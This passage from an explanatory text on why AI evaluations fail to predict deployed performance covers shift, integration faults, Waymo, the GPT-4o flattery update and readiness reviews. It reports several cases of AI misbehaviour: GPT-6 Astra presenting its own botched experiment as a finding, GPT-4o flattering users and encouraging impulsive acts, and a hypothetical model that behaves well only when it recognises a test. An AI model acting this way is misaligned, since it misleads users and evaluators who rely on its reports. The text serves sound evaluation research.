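At that specificity, the model would miss about 25 of every 100 high-risk women, compared with about 4 on the original data. The 95% interval for the Nigerian AUC runs from 0.822 to 0.905, so random variation in which records the hospitals supplied can't explain the drop.

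Expected calibration error measures how far the stated risks lie from the observed ones. The tester sorts n cases into groups with similar predictions, and for each group b of size n_b compares the average prediction with the share of cases that turned out positive:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |observed share in b − average prediction in b|

On the Nigerian records, the predicted risks were wrong by about 23 percentage points on average. A different share of high-risk women could cause that error by itself, and adjusting the probabilities would then correct it. The fall in AUC must have another cause, because an adjustment that keeps patients in the same order does not change the AUC. The women themselves, the measurements or the definition of high risk must also have differed.

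The source of the training data mattered about as much as the move to Nigeria. Models trained on one public collection kept an AUC of 0.920 on the Nigerian records, while those trained on another fell to 0.816. Simple logistic regression also held up better than the combined model. Before the comparison, the researchers removed 1,987 duplicate records, more than the 1,524 external records they used. If copies had remained in both the training and test data, the held-out score would have been too high from the start.

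The researchers applied the model to clinic records, so the test, which Yesil calls a deployment, does not show how midwives would have acted on the model's output. Yesil also draws a strong conclusion from the third of the sample with the highest blood glucose, about 127 women, for whom the AUC was 0.581 and the false-positive rate 66.7%. The interval for that AUC runs from 0.430 to 0.732, so the model may have been useless for these women or moderately good. The false-positive rate covers only the women in this group who were not at high risk, many of whom may not have had diabetes, so it does not mean that the model misclassified two-thirds of diabetic women, as Yesil writes.

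### School buses and driverless cars

Failures in a rare situation can be serious yet barely affect a system's average score. In December 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses that were stopped for children. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 such cases since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo updated the software to fix the problem.

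The count shows that the fault was real and the early repair was incomplete, but it doesn't give a failure rate. If Waymo's cars met 200 stopped buses in Austin in that period, they failed about one time in ten, and if they met 2,000, about one time in a hundred. The count also doesn't show whether Waymo's tests lacked stopped buses, which would make this a covariate shift, or included them but were too easy.

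*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often misuse reports of this kind. US regulators collect crash reports to spot problems, and the reports can be incomplete or describe the same crash twice. California's records of how often test drivers had to take over come from companies that chose their own routes and conditions. A company with more cars on busier streets will report more incidents even if its software is better.

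Dividing incidents by miles driven helps, but rare events need an enormous number of miles. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless system is no worse, a company that has had no deaths at all would need

n = −ln(0.05) / (1 / 100,000,000) ≈ 300 million miles

Lin and colleagues cite a study that compared 7.14 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving. That distance is enough to learn about common crashes but far too short to learn about deaths. The comparison also holds only for the cities, roads and weather in which the cars drove. Waymo was involved in the study and had mileage data that outsiders lacked, so Lin and colleagues want researchers doing such work to publish their methods and, where possible, let others repeat it.

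### General-purpose models on real work

For a language model, it is hard even to say what Q is, since users bring whatever task they have. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, approached this by giving models its own work. In October 2026 it tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Each task had a rubric, a list of the things Epoch would expect from an employee, and the score was the share of the list that the model's work satisfied. Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

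The table compares the leading models' work scores with their results on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The October index scores come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| | OpenAI model | Anthropic model |
|---|---|---|
| October: benchmark index | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | 164 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| October: Epoch's tasks | 65% | 65% |
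| November: benchmark index | About equal (GPT-6.2 Astra) | About equal (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| November: Epoch's tasks | 65% | 82% |

In October, two models with similar benchmark scores did equally well on real work, but in November two models with similar scores were 17 points apart. A developer at Epoch who had chosen between the November models by their index scores would have had no reason to expect this gap. However, the gap comes from a small number of tasks at one organisation. With 11 equally weighted tasks, scoring 100 instead of 0 on one task raises the average by nine points.

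In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), none of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard for employees. The paper explains that a score of 65% doesn't mean a model can do 65% of the job, because the rubric items it satisfies may be the easy ones and someone still has to find and fix the rest. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their answer-length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models.

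They attribute the gap mainly to how people build benchmarks. Most benchmarks contain tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models with a particular benchmark in mind. Models did better on Epoch's well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgement. The gap seems to come more from tests that measure the wrong thing than from a shift in the inputs.

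Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its set of work tasks because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps dropping the tasks that models master, the average work score will understate how much of Epoch's work they can do.

### The evaluation gap

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the weak connection between a model's test results before release and its usefulness or risk afterwards. They are mainly concerned with safety testing, where the gap could let a dangerous capability go undetected before release.

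A model that can tell tests from real use creates an unusual kind of covariate shift, in which the inputs differ in the cues that reveal a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Evaluators would measure a rate of 1%, which is 5% of the 20% of tests it doesn't recognise. More questions of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 5%. To measure the real rate, evaluators would need questions that look like real use, or records of real use.

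Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that the gap is systematic, and support this with 28 cases from education, software, health care and law. They do not say how they found or chose the cases, and their table presents every one as a system that scored well and then failed. A list of failures can show that the gap takes many forms, but not how often it occurs, because it leaves out the systems that scored well and worked. The paper also gives the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24 in different places, and a few of the cases are not failures of a deployed AI system. One is an inference from research on memory that AI summaries probably harm learning, and another concerns false alarms from ordinary heart monitors.

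The cases are more useful as illustrations, and few of them are mainly about distribution shift. In one, a program used by US health insurers and hospitals ranked patients by expected medical costs to choose whom to offer extra care. Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. Without the bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those the program enrolled automatically, instead of 17.7%. The program may have predicted costs well in every hospital and still failed to identify the patients who needed care.

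In another case, researchers found security flaws in about 40% of the programs written by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. They had deliberately chosen programming tasks in which such flaws are likely, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary code, and it describes a tool from 2021.

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring the change in what people can do:

utility = capability after using the system − capability before

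They would report this separately for each group of users and repeat the measurement over time, including a test without the system's help. The count of 183 sepsis patients is close to such a measure, because it shows what the alerts could have added to the care doctors already gave. Mondal and Bhardwaj concede that harder benchmarks would help with some problems, but point out that making a benchmark harder does not turn a measure of cost into a measure of need.

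### When held-out scores predict new ones

There is good evidence on the other side. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared accuracy on held-out data with accuracy on shifted data for a very wide range of models. Their tests included new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. In most of these, the models lay close to a straight line once the researchers had put both accuracies on the bell-curve scale that Recht and colleagues used:

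Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + b

The same line fitted models with different designs, settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training. With a slope a of 1 and a drop b of −0.45, about the drop on the new CIFAR-10 test, a model with 90% held-out accuracy would get 80% on the new data. One with 95% would get 88%, and one with 99% would get 97%. Every model loses accuracy, but the more accurate ones lose less and stay ahead. Under those conditions, years of work on a fixed benchmark also improve performance on other data.

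The line describes broad differences between models, so it doesn't conflict with the large differences that D'Amour and colleagues found between runs of the same training recipe. Those runs differ only in their scatter around the line, and a scatter of a few percentage points is hard to see on a chart that runs from 20% to 90%.

Miller and colleagues also found cases where the relation was weak. On some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10, and on images of tissue from a new hospital, models with nearly equal held-out accuracy had very different accuracy on the new data. Their mathematical model suggests why. The two accuracies of simple classifiers still fall on a line if a shift moves or rescales the data without altering the overall pattern of variation. But if the shift changes how the features vary together, models that rely on different features can have similar held-out accuracy and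 different accuracy on the new data.

Training on broader data can make a model more accurate on new kinds of data than its score on the original test would predict. In 2021 Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet and could classify photographs without training on ImageNet. CLIP and an ordinary ResNet-101 both scored 76.2% on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions, CLIP scored 72.3% and the ResNet 32.6%. Fang and colleagues (2022) traced most of this advantage to the variety of CLIP's training pictures rather than to the captions or the training method.

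The relation can also reverse. In a separate paper from 2022, Teney and colleagues trained many networks on the tissue images and encouraged them to rely on different features. Among some of these networks, higher held-out accuracy went with lower accuracy at the new hospital. They argue that earlier studies missed such patterns by comparing only models from ordinary training, which tend to use the same features. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) produced a reversal by combining wrong labels with irrelevant features in the training data. A model that uses those features to fit the wrong labels can score higher on data with the same faults and lower on data without them.

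Shortcuts are the simplest reason to expect a reversal. When Zech and colleagues made the hospital a better predictor of pneumonia, the held-out score rose but the score at a third hospital did not. The satellite and wildlife tests may contain fewer cues that switch from helpful to harmful. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that a benchmark on which accuracy follows the line is therefore a poor test of whether a method avoids shortcuts. The line is more reliable for ordinary changes of scene than for cases where a cue, such as a hospital's scanner, is tied to the answer during training.

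A developer without labels from the new setting can still get a hint of which situation applies. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek et al., 2022) found that where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree follows nearly the same line. The developer can therefore measure agreement on unlabelled photographs from the new clinic and use it to estimate accuracy there. Where accuracy did not follow a line, agreement usually didn't either, so a missing line in agreement is a warning. The method can't detect a change in what the correct answer is, because agreement between models depends only on the inputs.

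Labels from the new setting give a more direct answer, and not many are needed. The 382 Nigerian records were enough to place the model's AUC between 0.82 and 0.91 and to show that its predicted risks were badly wrong. They were too few to judge how well the model worked for women with high blood glucose. For that group, the hospitals would have needed to collect several times as many records.

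## Failures that appear when a model joins a larger system

A model that suits the data at a new clinic or company can still fail there, because other programs prepare its inputs and act on its outputs. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) describe how such failures arise at Google, where they work. They write that perhaps 5% of the code in a mature system does machine learning, while the rest collects and converts data, stores settings and passes results along. The paper is based on experience with live systems rather than experiments, so it explains how these failures happen but not how often.

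Programmers normally check software with unit tests, which run one part of a program on a chosen input and compare the output with the correct answer. End-to-end tests do the same for the whole program. Both require someone to specify the correct answer in advance, but developers mostly use machine learning for problems where nobody can do this.

### Changing one input changes everything

A model weighs its inputs together, so changing one can alter how much the model should rely on all the others. Sculley and colleagues call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and say it also applies to training settings and the choice of data. They warn that when several models are combined, improving one can make the combination worse.

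Suppose three models vote on each case, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then wrong in 2.8% of cases (3 · 0.1² · 0.9 + 0.1³). A developer replaces one model with another that is wrong only 8% of the time, but always on cases that one of the remaining models also gets wrong. A test of the new model alone would show an improvement, but the majority is now wrong in 8.2% of cases (0.08 + 0.02 · 0.1).

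In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the standing instructions for Claude Code, its programming assistant, limiting it to 25 words between actions and about 100 words in final answers. Weeks of internal testing showed no decline, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains. After users complained about quality, engineers removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed that the line had caused a 3% drop for two models. The line shortened answers as intended, so it would have passed a test of answer length, but in combination with other changes to the instructions it made the code worse.

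### Data prepared differently in training and in use

Training programs usually read stored records, while a live system has to calculate the same quantities from data as they arrive. Lavin and colleagues call a mismatch between the two "training-serving skew". In an example from Sculley and colleagues' list of configuration problems, one input is not available in the live system, so engineers have to use two substitutes.

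Timing can cause the same problem. A hospital database might file each blood test under the time when a nurse took the sample. In training, the model gets the result at that time, but in the live system the laboratory sends it two hours later, and the model gets a blank until then. The patients are the same, so this is not a distribution shift in the usual sense.

Unit tests miss the fault because the database and the live program each work as intended. The held-out test misses it too, because its examples come from the same database as the training data. A developer can find it by running the same patients' records through both programs and comparing the values that reach the model.

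### Outputs that shape later training data

A live model can influence the data used to train its successor. For example, a shop's recommendation program that learns from clicks gets no clicks on products it never shows. Sculley and colleagues suggest adding some randomness to what such a system shows. They also describe loops between separate systems. If one program chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, improving either one changes what users click on, and so what the other learns.

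OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a loop in language models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the word's uses, so the average Nerdy response used it about 78 times as often as the average response of any other kind. The reward used to train this personality had favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

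Developers often reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning examples, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never offered the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. This is consistent with a feedback loop, but the habit had also spread to ordinary answers during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI does not separate the two effects. No ordinary test would have flagged the problem, because a single answer that mentions a goblin can be good, and the increase was visible only across many answers and several models.

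### Unnoticed dependants

Other programs may use a model's output without the model's developers knowing. Suppose a bank's fraud model gives a score of 0.3 to payments that are fraudulent 60% of the time. Another team finds the scores in a log and writes a program that blocks every payment above 0.3. When the first team corrects the scores, 0.3 now means a 30% risk, and the second team's program starts blocking many legitimate payments. The first team's tests show an improvement, and the second team has no reason to run tests because it has changed nothing.

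Sculley and colleagues recommend restricting access to a model's output so its developers know who uses it. A team that depends on another model can also keep a frozen copy of it, but the copy may become outdated.

A model can also depend on an input that everyone has forgotten. In another of their examples, a company changes its product numbers but leaves the old ones in the database, and a model still uses them for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model loses an input it relies on.

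### How small error rates add up

A task with many steps resembles the strictest score in Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions, because a single error can spoil the whole result. If a system succeeds at 99% of steps and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets through 50 steps without an error is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

To complete 99% of such tasks without an error, a system would need to succeed at about 99.98% of its steps.

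If errors at different steps are not independent, a system that averages 99% accuracy per step could complete anywhere from 50% to 99% of 50-step tasks without error. The rate is 99% if one task in a hundred fails at every step and the others never fail. It falls to 50% if no task has more than one error, because the 50 errors expected in every hundred tasks then affect 50 different tasks. Clustered errors, like those Kelly and colleagues found, leave more tasks free of errors.

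A system that corrects its own mistakes also does better than the simple formula predicts. If it repairs four out of five errors before they matter, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and about 90% of 50-step tasks succeed.

An error in the software around a model can also cause the model to make errors. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code instead deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users reported that it was forgetful and repetitive.

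The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model's responses flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

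OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. It calls this an early assessment and gives no results from retraining with each change removed in turn, so each change's contribution remains uncertain.

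OpenAI's evaluations before release generally looked good, as did an A/B test, which compared how users responded to the old and new versions. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and decided to trust the positive results.

The A/B test used ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. People may rate a flattering answer highly, and training had also rewarded high ratings, so the test had the same weakness as the training. Adding more users would have made the result more precise without correcting that weakness.

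OpenAI found the problem while monitoring the model in the two days after its full release. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for flattery before release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measured results are good.

### Anthropic's serving faults

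In August and early September 2025, Claude's answers got worse because of three overlapping faults in the software and hardware settings that Anthropic used to run it. Anthropic describes these faults in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

One bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed work among servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

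Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so routing errors were not independent. If 0.8% of messages were misrouted at random, about a third of 50-message conversations would contain at least one misrouted message. If every conversation stayed on one server, the same overall error rate would affect only 0.8% of conversations, but every answer in them could be worse.

In another fault, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

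The remaining fault was a bug in a fast routine for finding the most probable tokens. Engineers had not noticed that a workaround for another problem was hiding it. Anthropic added the workaround in December 2024 because the software sometimes dropped the most probable next token. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could produce different results for which token was the most probable. In August 2025 Anthropic corrected this rounding problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug. The bug occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could appear or disappear when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

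Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups of users had missed these faults. One reason was that Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Another was that a fault affecting only some requests has a small effect on overall accuracy. If sending a request to the wrong server lowered accuracy from 80% to 60%, and 0.8% of requests were affected, overall accuracy would fall by 0.16 points, far less than the sampling error of about 1.8 points on a 500-question benchmark. Even with 16% affected, it would fall by only 3.2 points.

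User reports revealed the problem, although Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the live system.

### Code that was faster alone

A speed improvement can also disappear when a component joins a larger system. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that use language models to write faster GPU code. In one case, a language model rewrote a layer of an image-processing network. The new code was substantially faster when tested alone but made the full network slower.

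The difference came from the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The standalone test gave the layer new data each time, which the GPU had to fetch from slower memory. In the full network, the previous layer had just produced the data, so it was already in the cache. Suppose the old code takes 10 microseconds with data from slow memory and 4 with cached data, while the new code takes 6 and 5. The new code would then take 40% less time than the old code in the standalone test but 25% more in the network.

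Zeng and colleagues also describe faults that can stop code from working at all. A program may read slightly past the end of its data. In a standalone test, the neighbouring memory is often valid, so the program keeps running and can still give the right answer. In the full model, the same mistake can crash it. Code can also make a language model process a prompt faster without making it generate the answer faster.

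Running the full network revealed an effect on the layer's speed that the standalone test had not predicted. Zeng and colleagues therefore insert each piece of new code into the complete model and keep it only if the answers remain correct and the whole task gets faster by a set minimum. Across ten language-model tasks, this made the models on average 3.91 times faster than their basic versions on one type of GPU and 6.98 times faster on another. The gains over code written by experts were much less consistent. All the tests used a single GPU, so a busy service running on many GPUs would need its own checks.

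### Readiness levels

Lavin and colleagues designed their staged review process to catch such problems early. Each project has a readiness level from 0 to 9. To move up a level, it must pass a review in which a panel either approves the work or lists what remains to be done.

| Level | Work | Data | What the reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic ideas | Often none | Whether the mathematics is sound |
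| 1 | Small experiments | A real or synthetic sample | Scientific rigour |
| 2 | Proof of principle in a testbed | Public benchmarks or simulated data | Whether reproducible results support the claims |
| 3 | Prototype software | Much the same, with fixed subsets for testing | Software quality and version records |
| 4 | Proof of concept | Real data from the intended use | Usefulness, data quality, privacy and security |
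| 5 | Handover to product developers | More real data | Agreement on what the product must do |
| 6 | Product software | Data from other sources and altered inputs | Code quality and legal requirements |
| 7 | Integration with other systems | A fixed reference set and critical scenarios | Data handling and test coverage |
| 8 | Final trials | Live data | Every requirement, then whether to release |
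| 9 | Use and monitoring | Logged live data | Whether to return to an earlier level |

The review panel changes as the project advances. The head of a laboratory may review level 0 alone, while level 8 needs representatives of everyone with a stake in the product. A document called a TRL card stays with the project and records its data sources, assumptions and known weaknesses, so that engineers who join later don't have to rediscover them.

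The most important change in the data comes at level 4. Collecting medical records can take months, so a team may begin with a small or artificial sample, but it needs real data from the intended use to pass level 4. Google's eye classifier would have needed photographs taken in ordinary clinics to pass, and these could have exposed the rejected images problem before the system reached Thailand.

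A system is only as ready as its least ready part. If its parts have levels r₁ to r_k, then

system level = min(r₁, …, r_k)

The framework rates a system at the level of its lowest-rated part, so an eye classifier at level 8 that depends on upload software at level 4 makes a level 4 system. This stops a team from using an excellent model to excuse an untested connection. The rule can't show whether parts that work alone will also work together, since every part might be at level 8 when one starts to depend on another's mistake. The framework relies on the tests at level 7 to check how the parts work together.

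Those tests include checks for bad data at several points in the system. They also include metamorphic tests, which work like contrastive stress tests but can also check that the output changes as expected.

Any change to a system already in use sends it back to level 7 or lower. Under that rule, Anthropic's routine change to how it distributed requests would have required new integration tests. Those tests would have caught the fault only if they included the path that sent short requests to the wrong servers.

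### Shadow running, gradual release and monitoring

At level 8, Lavin and colleagues recommend shadow running, in which the new model receives live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs. This lets engineers see how the model handles real data without putting users at risk, but not how people respond to it, so a flattering model would look harmless unless someone checked its answers for flattery.

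In a gradual release, also called a canary release, a small share of users gets the new version first. If it fails, fewer people are affected and the developer can restore the old version. After its Claude Code problems in 2026, Anthropic promised to use gradual releases more and to add soak periods, which keep a change in limited use for a while before it reaches everyone. The extra time could help catch faults such as the one that appeared only after an hour's break.

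Small changes are hard to detect in a small release. Suppose users complain about 5% of the old version's answers and 6% of the new version's. A developer would need about 8,100 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level.

Monitoring continues after the full release. Sculley and colleagues suggest comparing how often a model predicts each outcome with how often that outcome occurs. If a spam filter marks 20% of messages as spam when only 10% are spam, it has a problem. This check is incomplete, because a program that marked a random 10% of messages would pass. Sculley and colleagues also recommend limiting automatic actions, for example by capping the number of messages a filter may mark before it alerts an engineer, and monitoring the programs that supply the model's data. Lavin and colleagues add that true outcomes often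 arrive late, so developers should store the model's outputs and score them when the outcomes are known.

### What 300 trouble-free trials show

A trial release without any failures still leaves room for a sizeable failure rate. The calculation that called for 300 million driverless miles without a death also works in reverse. The highest failure rate p that would still produce n trouble-free trials 5% of the time satisfies

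(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a service that handles a million requests a day would fail 10,000 times daily. If each trial tested one step of a 50-step task and errors are independent, that rate would spoil 39% of tasks. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure.

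Anthropic's routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests. At that rate, a random sample of 300 requests would have included none of the affected ones about 9% of the time.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If 300 requests come from three conversations, each tied to one server, they provide little more evidence about routing than three trials. It also assumes that someone recognises each failure. If the only measure was whether users liked the answers, 3,000 flattering answers could all be counted as successes.

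### How well the remedy holds up

Most support for the readiness framework comes from case studies of projects that used it. Lavin and colleagues describe an image classifier for recycling, a tool that detects defects in metal and abnormalities in brain tissue, software for particle physics, a medical diagnosis model and a NASA network of cameras that detects meteors. The meteor team says a level 4 review helped it deal with unbalanced data, and that it would probably have overlooked the solution otherwise. That is plausible, but there was no comparable team working without the framework. The paper calls the approach "proven", which is too strong for successes reported by people who developed or used it.

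Lavin and colleagues begin with the effect of random seeds, but no level of their framework sets how many seeds a team must try. Level 2 requires reproducible results without stating how many runs would show that, so a team could train one model that happened to get a good seed and take it through all the later reviews. Lavin and colleagues do recommend models that estimate their own uncertainty, but such an estimate measures the uncertainty in one model's predictions and may not show how another run would behave. A team could use a power calculation to choose the number of runs at level 2.

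Reviews also take time from engineers, managers and specialists. Lavin and colleagues reply that a subset of the process could be enough for simple uses, and that most projects start above level 0. The recycling project used an existing model and skipped levels 0, 1 and 3. Once a project has entered the process, however, it cannot skip any later level. Lavin and colleagues argue that finding problems early saves time overall, but they do not measure the time spent or saved.

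Teams set priorities by multiplying the probability that a requirement will fail by its importance on a scale from 1 to 10. A 5% chance of failure in a part rated 10 counts as much as a 50% chance in a part rated 1. The calculation directs effort towards serious risks, but the probabilities are often guesses, and a team can't include a failure that nobody has thought of.

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents test some of the measures the framework recommends, although they are not evaluations of the framework itself. OpenAI ran an A/B test and Anthropic released changes to small groups first, but both companies missed serious faults. Lavin and colleagues acknowledge that their process can't replace judgement, and compare it to "a pilot's checklist, not autopilot". At OpenAI, the expert testers' doubts were a better guide than the formal results, and a review panel would have helped only if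 it had been willing to delay the release because of those doubts.
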